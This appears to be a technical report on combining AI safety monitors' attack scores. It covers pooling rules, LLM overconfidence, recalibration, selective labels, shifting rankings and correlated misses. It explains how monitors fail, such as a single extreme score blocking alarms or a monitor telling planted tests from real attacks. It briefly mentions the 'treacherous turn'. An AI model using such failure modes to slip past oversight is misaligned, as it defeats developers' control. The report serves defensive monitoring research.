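Suppose three equally weighted monitors estimate the probability that an action is an attack. One gives 0.0001 and the other two give 0.8. The log-odds of 0.0001 are about −9.21 and those of 0.8 are about 1.39, so the average is (−9.21 + 1.39 + 1.39)/3, or about −2.15, which converts back to a probability of about 0.10. The linear pool gives 0.53 and the median gives 0.8. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, the linear pool and the median would raise an alarm, but the log-odds pool would not.

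The result depends heavily on how extreme the dissenting score is:

| Dissenting monitor's score | Log-odds pool | Linear pool | Median |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.57 | 0.8 |
| 0.01 | 0.35 | 0.54 | 0.8 |
| 0.0001 | 0.10 | 0.53 | 0.8 |
| 0.000001 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.8 |

In a linear pool, a model with a third of the weight can never move the answer by more than a third. A log-odds pool has no such limit, because log-odds are unbounded. Any score below about 0.059 from the dissenting monitor outweighs the other two and brings the pool below 0.5. Even if that monitor's weight were cut to 14%, a score of 0.0001 would still keep the pool below 0.5.

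A score of exactly 0 has infinite log-odds, so the developer needs a special rule for it. *Two Heads Are Better Than One* (Peng, Luo and colleagues, 2026) follows a common convention that sets the combined forecast to 0 if any forecast is 0 and none is 1. Under that rule, a model that rounds 0.0001 down to 0 overrides every other model in the pool.

### When an extreme score deserves its influence

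A confident model should sometimes have more influence on the combined forecast. *No-Regret Learning with Unbounded Losses* (Neyman and Roughgarden, 2022) gives an example in which one expert assigns an outcome a probability of 0.1% and another assigns it 50%. The log-odds pool gives about 3% and the linear pool about 25%. If the first expert is calibrated, 0.1% reflects very strong evidence, while 50% reflects no evidence either way, so an answer near 3% is more sensible.

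If the three monitors were calibrated, Bayes' rule would show how to combine their scores. Suppose that half of all actions are attacks and that the monitors' evidence is independent, given whether the action is an attack. A score of 0.8 then means odds of 4 to 1 in favour of an attack, and two such scores give 16 to 1. A score of 0.0001 means 9,999 to 1 against. The combined odds are about 625 to 1 against, which is a 0.0016 probability of an attack. The log-odds pool gives the confident monitor too little influence here because it averages the log-odds when they should be added.

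But suppose only 1% of actions are attacks, so the odds before any evidence are 99 to 1 against an attack. A report of 0.0001 lowers the odds of an attack by a factor of only about 100, while a report of 0.8 raises them from 1-to-99 to 4-to-1, a factor of 396. The two reports of 0.8 look less confident, but each reflects stronger evidence, and the correct combined probability is about 0.94.

That figure is correct only if the two monitors found different things. If both reacted to the same suspicious phrase, their evidence counts only once, and the correct probability drops to about 0.04. The correct probability for the same three scores can therefore be 0.0016, 0.94 or 0.04, but the log-odds pool gives 0.10 in every case. To give extreme scores the right amount of influence, a developer has to know the base rate, how much the monitors' evidence overlaps, and whether the scores are calibrated.

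Calibration is hard to check for extreme probabilities. To show with 95% confidence that at most 1 in 10,000 of the actions a monitor scores at 0.0001 are attacks, a developer would need about 30,000 such actions with no attacks among them.

### How overconfident are language models?

Expected calibration error is the usual measure of miscalibration. Answers are grouped by stated confidence, and the error is the average gap between each group's mean confidence and its share of correct answers, weighted by group size. A model that always reports 90% confidence and is right 80% of the time has an error of 0.10.

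Hu (2026), in *Safety-Flag*, tested models as content moderators on about 1,400 items from seven safety benchmarks, half harmful and half benign. The six general-purpose models were small open-weight ones, much weaker than today's best. Each model chose whether to flag an item, and Hu took its confidence from the probabilities it gave to the two possible answers. All six were overconfident:

| Model | Accuracy | Harmful items missed | Calibration error | Log loss (nats) |
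|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | 86% | 9% | 0.126 | 1.53 |
| Gemma-2-9B | 83% | 8% | 0.168 | 1.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 80% | 26% | 0.195 | 2.44 |
| Mistral-7B | 75% | 10% | 0.197 | 1.26 |
| OLMo-2-7B | 68% | 54% | 0.127 | 0.73 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 54% | 8% | 0.368 | 1.42 |

A moderator that answered 0.5 every time would have a log loss of 0.69 nats, which is lower than that of any of these models. Compared with that moderator, the models' confident mistakes raised their loss more than their correct answers lowered it. Bayesian averaging could also choose badly among them. OLMo-2-7B, the least overconfident model, has the lowest loss by more than 0.5 nats per item, so it would typically have 99% of the weight after about ten items, even though it is one of the least accurate and misses over half of the harmful content.

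An average calibration error can also hide the mistakes that matter most for monitoring. OLMo-2-7B's error was 0.063 on benign items but 0.310 on harmful ones. Dedicated safety classifiers were better calibrated overall, with an average error of 0.13 on benchmarks that did not overlap with their known training data, compared with 0.205 for the general models.

A classifier may give an extreme score because it reacts to a single phrase. In *Safety Reconstructed*, Lek, Mălan and colleagues (2026) revealed prompts to safety classifiers from left to right, in steps of 10%, and recorded how the scores changed. Existing classifiers often jumped from a low score to near-certainty when an unsafe-looking fragment appeared. In one example, the phrase "credit card details" largely determined the verdict, and moving it within the prompt could reverse the decision. On held-out benchmarks, the calibration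 error was 0.138 for the classifier Qwen3Guard and 0.088 for the researchers' own classifier, which compares how well the labels "safe" and "unsafe" explain the whole text.

Tian, Han and colleagues (2025) report in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge* that when language models grade other models' answers, the graders' stated confidence also significantly exceeds how often they are correct.

*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Nel, 2025) tested five leading models of late 2025 on the same 300 questions from the prediction market Kalshi, all of which resolved after the models' training data ended. When the models stated more than 90% confidence, they were wrong 15% to 32% of the time. The prompt asked for confidence that the answer was "yes", but the results suggest that models often gave their confidence in a "no" answer instead. The published Brier scores and calibration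 errors therefore probably make the models look worse than they were.

Other studies find both overconfidence and underconfidence. In *Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025), GPT-4.1 was close to calibrated for forecasts up to about 70% and much too confident above that. But when the prompt asked for the forecast in the form of a story, two Claude Sonnet models gave about 50% to events that happened 80% of the time. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) found that one model tended to be overconfident on questions from the prediction market Polymarket and underconfident on questions from the economic database DBnomics.

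The right correction can thus differ even between similar systems. Moving averaged forecasts away from 0.5 helped Alur and colleagues. *Logically Consistent Accurate Forecasts* (2026) tried a fixed correction of this kind on another system's averages, multiplying their log-odds by √3, but the Brier score worsened slightly, from 0.152 to 0.154.

### Recalibrating each model

If a model has a consistent bias, a developer can correct it before combining its forecasts with others. The standard method, Platt scaling, adjusts the log-odds with two numbers, a and b, fitted to past outcomes:

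corrected log-odds = a × original log-odds + b

Temperature scaling is a simpler version that only divides the log-odds by a number T. A value above 1 pulls probabilities towards 0.5. Hu's six models needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. Fitting one temperature for each model on half of the items reduced that model's calibration error on the other half by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0.

A temperature of 4 would raise the dissenting monitor's score from 0.0001 to about 0.09. With the other two scores still at 0.8, the log-odds pool would rise from 0.10 to 0.54 and the alarm would sound. Temperature scaling never moves a probability across 0.5, so it can change the pool's verdict without changing any monitor's own verdict at that threshold.

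The gains for forecasters can be large. In *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty* (2026), Platt scaling cut Claude Sonnet 4's calibration error from 0.104 to 0.034 and its Brier score from 0.146 to 0.129. It did not change how well the model ranked events that happened above those that did not. That score stayed at 0.723, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Platt scaling with a positive *a* keeps the forecasts in the same order, so it cannot help a model tell likely events from unlikely ones. The paper's own calibrator, which according to Xu and colleagues also reads text, raised the ranking score to 0.742 when its training data included human forecasts.

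Recalibration also reduces justified confidence along with unjustified confidence, because it changes all forecasts with the same original probability in the same way. If a monitor gives 0.0001 both to a harmless file read that it has interpreted correctly and to a complex command that it has misinterpreted, a temperature of 4 raises both to 0.09.

Every such correction needs past outcomes and may not carry over to new material. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* fits a separate offset for each source of questions to correct its model's opposite biases. For language-model judges, *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) points out that earlier studies of confidence had not tested whether a correction fitted on one task works on another. A monitor faces this problem whenever attackers change their methods. Developers with access to a model's internals could also estimate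 confidence from the model's internal activity using a simple classifier called a linear probe, which *Calibrating LLM Judges* (2025) explores.

### Clipping extreme probabilities

Clipping, which requires no data on past outcomes, replaces any probability below a chosen floor or above a chosen ceiling with the nearest limit. *When Do Language Models Add Value?* (2026) uses limits of 0.000001 and 0.999999 before converting forecasts to log-odds. Limits this wide prevent infinite values but do little to reduce the influence of an extreme forecast. In the three-monitor example, a clipped score of 0.000001 would still pull the log-odds pool down to 0.02.

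Tighter limits restrict both kinds of influence. With limits of 0.01 and 0.99, the dissenting monitor can pull the pool no lower than 0.35, and a model can lose at most 4.6 nats on any forecast. The developer would need a floor of about 0.06 to stop the dissenting monitor from outvoting two monitors at 0.8.

Clipping also removes real differences between scores. A monitor with a floor of 0.01 gives the same score to an action it had rated at 0.005 and to one it had rated at 0.000001, so reviewers can't use the score to decide which to check first. Temperature scaling would keep their order. Clipped scores are also wrong on average when extreme confidence is justified. For example, 10,000 harmless actions at the floor would imply 100 attacks. If an event has a true probability of 0.999, clipping an accurate forecast to 0.99 adds an average of 0.007 nats of log loss. That is small for one item,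 but over thousands of routine items it is enough to change the weights.

### Why exaggeration can pay

Overconfidence can be a strategy as well as an honest mistake if the people who supply a forecaster gain money or reputation when it has more weight in the pool. *Online Prediction with Selfish Experts* (Roughgarden and Schrijvers, 2017) uses the example of pollsters, whom the website FiveThirtyEight rated and weighted by past performance.

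One rule multiplies an expert's weight by 1 − η|p − r|, where p is the reported probability, r is the outcome (1 or 0) and η is the learning rate. If the expert believes the event has probability b, the expected multiplier is a straight line in p with slope η(2b − 1). A straight line has its maximum at one end, so the expert does best by reporting 1 when b is above 0.5 and 0 when it is below. If one expert believes the probability is 0.49 and another believes it is 1, their beliefs average 0.745, which favours the event, but they report 0 and 1, which average 0.5.

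Roughgarden and Schrijvers prove that honesty always maximises an expert's expected weight only if the multiplier applied to that weight is a proper score. The multiplier in Bayesian averaging is not a proper score. It is the probability the expert gave to the actual outcome, so an expert who believes 0.7 expects a multiplier of 0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3 = 0.58 from reporting honestly and 0.70 from reporting 1. The exaggerated report also has a 30% chance of permanently reducing the expert's weight to zero. Because log loss is proper, honesty does maximise the expected logarithm of the weight, which matters for steady growth over a long record. Exaggeration suits an expert who gains a lot from a large weight and loses little if the weight falls to zero.

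Hedge on the Brier score leaves a smaller incentive to exaggerate. With a learning rate of 0.5, an expert who believes the probability is 0.7 gets the highest expected multiplier by reporting about 0.75. Replacing Hedge's exponential with the multiplier 1 − η(p − r)² removes the incentive, provided experts care only about their weight before the rule rescales it.

An expert's influence usually depends on its share of the total weight. Freeman, Pennock and colleagues (2020), in *No-Regret and Incentive-Compatible Online Learning*, show that an expert can then increase its expected share by exaggerating, even with that multiplier. In their example, one expert believes 0.5 and all the others report 0. If the event happens, the others lose weight, so each unit of weight the first expert keeps is a larger share of the total. The first expert therefore benefits from reporting slightly above 0.5,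 which keeps more of its weight if the event happens and less if it doesn't. With three experts and a learning rate of 0.5, its best report is about 0.53.

Freeman and colleagues solve this by comparing each expert with the pool:

new weight = old weight × (1 − η × (expert's loss − weighted average loss))

The new weights sum to one without rescaling, and each expert's weight depends linearly on its own loss, so with a proper score an honest report is always best for the next round. On forecasts of 267 American football games, this rule performed almost identically to the standard linear update when both received the same forecasts. Hedge did better than either but doesn't guarantee that honest reporting is best. Under the new rule, experts who plan several rounds ahead still have some incentive to exaggerate, though the gains from doing so in the paper's examples were very small.

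The problem arises when companies compete for influence over the combined forecast, or when a developer trains or selects models by the weight they receive. Being in a pool does not by itself give a language model such an incentive.

### Learning the weights of a log-odds pool

Extreme forecasts also limit what any rule for learning log-odds weights can guarantee. Neyman and Roughgarden give an example with two experts, one of whom must start with at least half of the weight. Suppose this expert gives the first outcome a probability of e⁻⁵⁰⁰, the other gives it 0.5, and the outcome happens. The pool's log loss is at least about 250 nats, while the second expert's is only 0.69. If the second expert is perfect from then on, the pool can never make up the difference. Over 500 items, its average loss exceeds that expert's by at least about 0.5 nats per item, however the weights change after the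 first item.

They avoid this by assuming that every expert is calibrated, though an opponent may still choose how the experts' forecasts relate to one another. With calibrated experts, their learning method's expected regret grows no faster than √T log T over T items, so the average regret per item shrinks towards zero. Regret is measured against the best fixed set of log-odds weights, which is a higher standard than the best single expert.

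The same bound on growth holds without exact calibration, as long as no expert understates the probability of any outcome by more than some constant factor. In Nel's test, models that stated over 90% confidence gave the opposite answer a probability of about 5% on average, but that answer was right 15% to 32% of the time. They understated its probability by a factor of roughly two to seven, which the condition could allow. But the condition also has to hold when a monitor outputs a probability of 0.0001. A single suspicious or reassuring phrase may have produced that score, and few developers have enough labelled cases to check it.

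## Can a track record show which monitor will catch a rare attack?

A track record usually can't show which monitor will catch a rare attack. Nearly every action a monitor scores is harmless, so its record mostly measures how it scores harmless actions. The record contains few attacks and leaves out those nobody noticed, and the next attack may be of a different kind.

### Harmless traffic can decide the weights

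Suppose monitor A gives every action a 0.001 probability of being an attack, while monitor B gives harmless actions 0.01 and attacks 0.9. On a harmless action, A's log loss is −ln 0.999, about 0.001 nats, and B's is −ln 0.99, about 0.010 nats. Over 10,000 harmless actions, the difference adds up to about 90 nats in A's favour, so Bayesian averaging gives B almost no weight.

On an attack, A loses 6.9 nats and B loses 0.1, so B gains about 6.8 nats on A. B needs 14 attacks to overtake A. A still has 89% of the weight after 13, and B has 99% after 14. If fewer than about one action in 750 is an attack, A ends up with more weight in the long run.

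Yet A is useless as a monitor because it gives every action the same score. With an alarm threshold of 0.5, B catches every attack and A catches none, while neither raises a false alarm. A leads only because its constant score is closer to the true probability on harmless actions.

The Brier score is less of a problem here, since squaring makes small probabilities much smaller. A's lead after 10,000 harmless actions is 0.99, and two attacks are enough to put B ahead. But if B gave harmless actions 0.1 instead of 0.01, it would need about 100 attacks to overtake A, even on the Brier score.

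Counting errors instead of scoring probabilities doesn't remove the problem. Hu compares content moderators by their expected cost per item:

cost = (1 − π) × false-alarm rate + π × λ × miss rate

Here π is the share of items that are harmful and λ is the weight given to a miss relative to a false alarm. When at most 5% of items are harmful, the preferred model is OLMo-2-7B, which misses 54% of them. With π at 5% and λ at 1, its average loss is 0.12, compared with 0.18 for Qwen2.5-32B, which misses 9%. A moderator that never flagged anything would have a loss of only 0.05. If one item in a thousand were harmful, λ would have to be about 190 before any of the other five open models had a lower loss than OLMo-2-7B.

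Existing safety classifiers tend to err by missing harmful items rather than by flagging harmless ones. *Poly-Guard* (2025) found that their precision, the share of flagged items that are harmful, is consistently well above their recall, the share of harmful items they flag.

### Attacks that never enter the record

A track record can include only the attacks that someone has identified. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026), a paper on diagnosing heart disease, explains that if an earlier decision determines which cases get a label, the labelled cases are not a random sample. In medicine this is called verification bias. Doctors order the definitive test mainly for patients who already look ill. *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels* (2024) lists social media moderation among the fields with selective labels.

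Suppose monitors C and D face 100 attacks. Both catch 55 of them, C alone catches 15, D alone catches 25, and 5 get past both. D is the better monitor, with 80 catches to C's 70. But C has nearly all the weight, so the alarm sounds only when C flags something, and staff review only the alarms. The record therefore contains only the 70 attacks that C caught. On that record, C's catch rate is 100% and D's is 79% (55 of 70), so the weight stays on C.

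The problem gets worse if the developer treats unreviewed actions as harmless. The 25 attacks that only D caught then count as D's false alarms. Each one, scored at 0.9, adds 2.3 nats to D's loss, which lowers D's weight even though D was right.

Reviewing everything that either monitor flags would rank the monitors correctly, with C catching 74% and D 84% of the 95 known attacks. The record would still omit the five attacks that both missed. A record built this way always has an all-wrong rate (the share of attacks that every monitor missed) of zero, but defence in depth depends on the true rate. *Learning under selective labels in the presence of expert consistency* (2018) makes the same point about human and machine judges, whose accuracy nobody can assess on cases without labels.

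Some missed attacks are discovered later because they cause visible damage, but attacks designed to stay hidden are the least likely to be discovered this way. A developer can also have staff review a random sample of unflagged actions, but if attacks are very rare, they may have to read tens of thousands of actions to find one.

### How many attacks a comparison needs

Even with perfect labels, a few dozen attacks are too few to estimate a low miss rate well. If a monitor misses 5% of attacks, the chance that it catches 60 in a row is 0.95⁶⁰, or about 4.6%. So a monitor that catches all 60 test attacks could still have a miss rate of about 5%, at the usual 95% confidence level. Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues (1995), in *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred*, recommend that surgeons use a simple version of this calculation, in which the upper limit on a complication's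 rate is about 3/n after n operations without it.

That limit is a poor basis for choosing between monitors. A monitor with no misses in 60 attacks has an upper limit of about 5%, while one with 10 misses in 600 has an upper limit of about 2.8%, mostly because its test was larger. Winkler, Smith and Fryback, in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero Numerator Problems*, warn that such cautious limits can backfire when people use them in further calculations or decisions.

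Comparing two monitors takes far more data. To distinguish miss rates p₁ and p₂ with 80% power (an 80% chance of detecting the difference) at the 5% significance level, the standard formula for the number of attacks per monitor is

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

For miss rates of 2% and 5%, this gives about 585 attacks for each monitor, or 1,170 in total if the two face different attacks.

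Testing both monitors on the same attacks requires fewer in total than using a separate set for each. McNemar's test compares two models using only the items that one got right and the other got wrong. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) used it to compare safety classifiers. About 590 shared attacks are enough if the monitors' misses are independent, and about 260 are enough if the better monitor misses only attacks that the other also misses.

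Few developers have that many real attacks. Anthropic measured a 17% miss rate on 52 real actions, which is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 30%.

Bayesian averaging can give one monitor nearly all the weight before there is enough data to tell which monitor is better. Suppose two monitors start with equal weight and score harmless actions identically, and each gives 0.9 to the attacks it catches and 0.001 to those it misses. One misses 2% of attacks and the other 5%. Each extra miss divides a monitor's relative weight by 900. After 60 attacks, if misses are independent, there is about a 12% chance that the better monitor has missed more attacks, which would give the worse monitor at least 900 times as much weight.

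### New data can reorder the monitors

All these calculations assume that future attacks resemble past ones. But attackers abandon methods that monitors catch and keep those that work, so the catches in a record partly measure performance against methods that are going out of use. Ordinary changes in deployment, such as a new tool or a new group of users, can have a similar effect.

Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, tested how well classifiers for malicious prompts work on new datasets. The classifiers were linear probes on the internal activity of four language models, and the prompts came from 18 public datasets. Fomin first ran a standard test, with training and test prompts drawn from the same datasets, and then repeatedly left one dataset out of training and tested on it. Fomin measured performance by AUC, the probability that a classifier scores a randomly chosen malicious prompt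 higher than a randomly chosen benign one.

| Language model | AUC, standard test | AUC, unseen datasets |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |

The four classifiers score almost the same on the standard test, with Llama's slightly behind. On unseen datasets, Llama's ranks second, well ahead of the two Qwen classifiers. The differences are even larger on single datasets. In one, the Llama classifier detected 98.9% of attacks, while the smaller Qwen classifier detected none.

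A likely contributor is that classifiers learn to recognise datasets as well as attacks. Many of the datasets were entirely malicious or entirely benign, so any clue to an item's origin also revealed its label. A separate classifier identified an item's dataset from Llama's internal features 96.6% of the time. But removing the shortcuts that Fomin identified barely changed the result, so those shortcuts may not be the main cause.

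Young compared safety classifiers on 1,300 prompts from public sources and 145 written for the study. The last column covers all harmless prompts in both sets.

| Classifier | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Accuracy, harmless prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 91.2% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 91.8% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | 88.0% |
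| ShieldGemma-2B | 66.2% | 27.6% | 94.3% |
| Nemotron-Safety-8B | 64.8% | 24.1% | 89.8% |
| LlamaGuard-3-1B | 60.9% | 51.0% | 64.1% |
| ShieldGemma-9B | 57.5% | 29.7% | 95.9% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | 65.7% |
| LlamaGuard-3-8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 97.3% |

The best classifier on public prompts falls to fifth on new ones, while the sixth rises to first and the eighth to second. The rank correlation between the two rankings is only about 0.1, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship.

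Some of this reordering comes from the mix of prompts. About 93% of the new prompts were harmful, compared with 62% of the public ones, which favours classifiers that readily flag prompts as harmful. The two classifiers that did best on the new prompts have by far the lowest accuracy on harmless prompts. With only 145 new prompts, the accuracies are also uncertain by about 8 percentage points. The evidence that accuracy fell overall is much stronger than the evidence for the new ranking.

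*GuardNet* (2026) reports that one detector had a perfect F1 score, which combines precision and recall, on a test that overlapped with public data, but scored zero on unseen items. The paper attributes this to memorisation. But Fomin tested what appears to be the same detector and found that it caught no direct requests for harmful content, a category it wasn't built to detect, so the unseen items may have been outside its intended use. Either explanation would make its earlier score a bad guide to its performance on the new items.

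The ranking of monitors can change when their task changes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (She, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) tested five safety classifiers by adding harmless retrieved documents to the material they judged. On average, the documents changed 11% of verdicts on users' requests and 8% on models' replies, usually from right to wrong. GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of the five on requests and the least stable on replies. The ranking also depends on the measure used. In the tests by Lek and colleagues, Qwen3Guard was best at ranking unsafe items above safe ones, while the researchers' own classifier had the best F1 score at a fixed threshold.

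Some rankings are stable. Dropping any one of the seven benchmarks left Hu's ranking of moderators unchanged. *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards* (2026) rewrote test questions for 47 general-purpose models and found a rank correlation of 0.997 between the old and new results. The rewritten questions kept the same meaning, though. Past rankings seem fairly dependable for new examples of familiar material and much less so for new kinds of attack.

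### Monitors that differ only when the stakes are high

Under Bayesian averaging, two monitors that have agreed on every item so far keep their initial weight ratio, even if one of them would let a catastrophic action through.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) uses this fact in a proof about a Bayesian system that learns to imitate a trusted person. The proof pairs each candidate model of the person with a second model that makes identical predictions until some event first happens, then behaves differently. Before the event, the ratio between the two models' weights depends only on the prior, however much data the system sees. In the paper's setting, a model's prior weight halves for every extra bit in its program.

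The situation is worse if the unreliable monitor is slightly better at routine items. Even a small lead eventually gives it nearly all the weight, and the monitor that would have caught the catastrophic action loses its influence.

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2021), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, propose a way to act safely despite this. Their imitator keeps every model whose posterior weight is at least a small fraction α of the combined weight of that model and those ranked above it. It takes each possible action with the lowest probability that any of these models gives that action, and asks the person with the remaining probability. If three such models give "allow" probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.3, the lowest values are 0.3 for "allow" and 0.1 for "block", so the imitator allows 30% of the time, blocks 10% and asks the person 60%.

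If the true model is in the set with prior weight w, it always stays among the models under consideration with probability at least 1 − α/w. Requests for help also become rarer over time. If θ is the probability of asking at each step, the expected sum of θ³ over all steps is at most

(number of actions) × (24/w + 12) / α³

With two actions, w = 0.001 and α = 0.00001, this limit is about 5 × 10¹⁹. But in a simulation with about half a million candidate models, the imitator asked for help an average of only 487 times in 32,768 steps, and the bad outcome it was meant to avoid never happened in 20 runs.

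In the discussion of *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Cohen's post about the paper, AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano gave an example of why the number of requests can be large. It has 100 models, one correct and 99 bad, and 100 decisions. On one decision, all 99 bad models recommend the same catastrophic action and only the correct model disagrees. On each of the others, a different bad model is the only one to disagree. Every decision has a single dissenter, so the system can't identify the dangerous decision in advance and has to ask nearly every time. Cohen replied that this pattern is very unlikely in practice, because most wrong models would make mistakes early and be ruled out quickly by the data.

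More fundamentally, the guarantee requires the true model to be in the set, and no monitor in a pool is a true model of which actions are attacks. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda acknowledge that this requirement is unrealistic in many settings.

Researchers disagree about how likely AI systems are to behave well in training and then pursue unwanted goals after deployment, a pattern that *Formal Inner Alignment, Prospectus* calls a "treacherous turn". Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, argue that the main reasons given for expecting extinction risk from systems trained to imitate humans are mistaken, including the one based on deceptive behaviour in training. But a monitor with no hidden goal can also do well in training and then fail after deployment, because it may never have seen a high-stakes case.

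### Scoring attacks and harmless items separately

The direct way to keep harmless traffic from dominating a monitor's score is to report separate scores for harmless actions and attacks. Monitor A from the first example has an average log loss of 0.001 on harmless actions and 6.9 on attacks, while Monitor B has 0.010 and 0.105. Anyone who sees all four numbers would choose B.

A rule for learning weights needs performance on attacks and harmless actions combined into a single number, so the developer has to decide how much each class counts. With 14 attacks and 10,000 harmless actions, giving the classes equal importance means counting each attack as much as 714 harmless actions. If the developer does this by multiplying the loss on attacks by 714, one attack moves the log of the weight ratio by nearly 5,000 nats, which almost permanently decides which monitor dominates. Dividing the loss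 on harmless actions by 714 gives the classes the same relative importance, but an attack then moves the log of the ratio by only 6.8 nats. This still changes the ratio by a factor of 900, so chance has a large effect when attacks are few.

Class weighting also changes which probability earns the best score. If an action has a true probability q of being an attack and attacks count c times as much, the expected loss is lowest at

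p = cq / (cq + 1 − q)

For q = 0.001 and c = 714, a monitor scores best by reporting about 0.42. Weighted scores therefore favour monitors that exaggerate the danger, unless the developer first adjusts the monitors' probabilities to the new balance and converts them back afterwards.

Weighting errors by harm works the same way, except that c reflects the relative harm of a miss. With a miss penalty of 10, Hu's comparison shifts towards models that miss less. Someone still has to choose the penalty, and a single value can't reflect the harm of both a deleted test file and a stolen password database.

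Neither kind of weighting adds attacks to the record or makes old ones more like new ones. Fomin tried seven standard corrections when training the classifiers, including class balancing and several kinds of reweighting. The best one raised average accuracy on unseen datasets by 0.7 percentage points, and none closed the gap between that accuracy and accuracy on the standard test.

### Planted test cases

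A developer can add known attacks to the monitors' normal traffic. The developer then knows for certain which cases are attacks and can record those that every monitor misses, which makes it possible to estimate how often all the monitors are wrong at once. Planting attacks also makes large samples possible. Anthropic's experiment with 1,053 planted commands had more than enough cases to distinguish a 2% miss rate from a 5% one, provided the cases were varied. A thousand versions of one idea would provide much less information than a thousand different attacks.

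The developer should keep planted cases separate when estimating how common attacks are, because the developer chooses how many to plant. It is harder to tell whether planted cases are as difficult to catch as real attacks. Anthropic's classifier missed a smaller share of the planted commands than of the real actions, but the sample of real actions is too small to show that the planted ones were easier.

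Fomin's warning about choosing datasets also applies here. Tests built with similar methods understate the fall in performance on new material, and tests unlike real traffic can overstate or understate the fall. A developer can plant only the kinds of attack that somebody has thought of. A planted test also lacks the real consequences of a catastrophe, so a monitor that can tell tests from real attacks may pass every test and still fail when the danger is real.

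## How much protection is lost when one monitor dominates and failures are shared?

A pool of monitors can lose protection in two ways. If one monitor has nearly all the weight, the pool misses attacks that only the others catch. If the monitors tend to miss the same attacks, the others catch few attacks that the dominant one misses. A developer can fix the first problem by changing the weights or the alarm rule, but fixing the second requires different monitors.

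### What weight collapse costs

In the earlier pool, with weights of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 and an alarm threshold of 0.5, the two low-weight monitors can't raise an alarm by themselves, even together, so the pool misses almost the same 10% of attacks as the high-weight monitor.

A monitor can block alarms long before its weight reaches 0.97. If it gives 0 and all the others give 1, the combined score equals the others' total weight. At a threshold of 0.5, any monitor with more than half the weight can prevent an alarm by itself. Under Bayesian averaging with three monitors, a lead of 0.7 nats over each of the other two gives a monitor more than half the weight. A monitor that gains 0.02 nats per item on each of them has this lead after 35 items.

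Lowering the threshold is a poor remedy. The two light monitors could raise an alarm on their own only if the threshold were 0.03 or less, and the pool would then flag every action that the heavy monitor scores above about 0.03.

Equal weights recover only part of the lost protection. Suppose a monitor gives 0.99 to attacks it catches and 0.05 to those it misses. With three equally weighted monitors, the combined score is about 0.36 if one catches the attack, which is too low to trigger the alarm, and about 0.68 if two do, which is high enough. The pool therefore misses an attack whenever at least two monitors miss it. If each monitor independently misses 10% of attacks, the pool misses 3 × 0.1² × 0.9 + 0.1³ = 2.8% of them. If the weights collapse onto one monitor, the miss rate rises to 10%. Lowering it to 0.1%, the rate at which all three monitors miss, would also require an alarm that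 any one monitor can trigger.

Weight collapse also removes the low-weight monitors' false alarms. The collapse is a real loss only if the developer would have accepted those false alarms to get the extra catches.

### The joint miss rate of two monitors

All these figures assume independent misses. For two monitors, a simple identity gives the joint miss rate at any error correlation. Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026), in *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, apply it to safeguards for language models:

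joint miss rate = p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two monitors' miss rates, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, counting a miss as 1 and a catch as 0. The identity rearranges the definition of correlation, which is the covariance divided by the product of the standard deviations. The covariance is the joint miss rate minus p₁p₂, and each monitor's standard deviation is √(p(1 − p)), where p is its miss rate.

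If each monitor misses 10% of attacks, the joint miss rate is 0.01 + 0.09ρ. The table below compares this rate with the 10% that the pool misses when one monitor dominates and the 1% that both would miss if their misses were independent. Losses are in percentage points.

| Error correlation | Both miss | Loss from weight collapse | Loss from correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0% | 9.0 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 3.7% | 6.3 | 2.7 |
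| 0.6 | 6.4% | 3.6 | 5.4 |
| 1 | 10.0% | 0 | 9.0 |

The loss from weight collapse is the share of attacks that only the ignored monitor catches, which equals the dominant monitor's 10% miss rate minus the joint miss rate. The loss from correlation is the joint miss rate minus the 1% expected if the monitors failed independently, and changing the weights can't recover it. The two losses always add up to 9 percentage points. Dominance therefore loses the most protection when the monitors have different weaknesses, and loses none if they always fail together.

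Correlation reduces the value of a second monitor without removing it. At a correlation of 0.6, the second monitor still catches 36% of the attacks that the first one misses, compared with 90% at zero correlation.

If two monitors have different miss rates, their misses can overlap completely and still have a low correlation. Suppose the first monitor misses 10% of attacks, the second misses 2%, and the first misses every attack that the second misses. The first monitor then adds nothing to the second, yet the correlation is only 0.43, the highest value possible with those two miss rates.

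If a rule flags an action only when at least one monitor's own score reaches the threshold, its miss rate can't be lower than the joint miss rate, the share of attacks that every monitor misses. Linear pools have this limit because an average can't exceed the largest score in it. A rule that adds up evidence can catch some of the attacks that every monitor misses. Suppose 1% of actions are attacks, the threshold is 0.5, and three calibrated monitors with independent evidence each give an action 0.3. No score reaches the threshold, but each raises the odds of an attack about 42-fold, and the correct combined probability is above 0.99.

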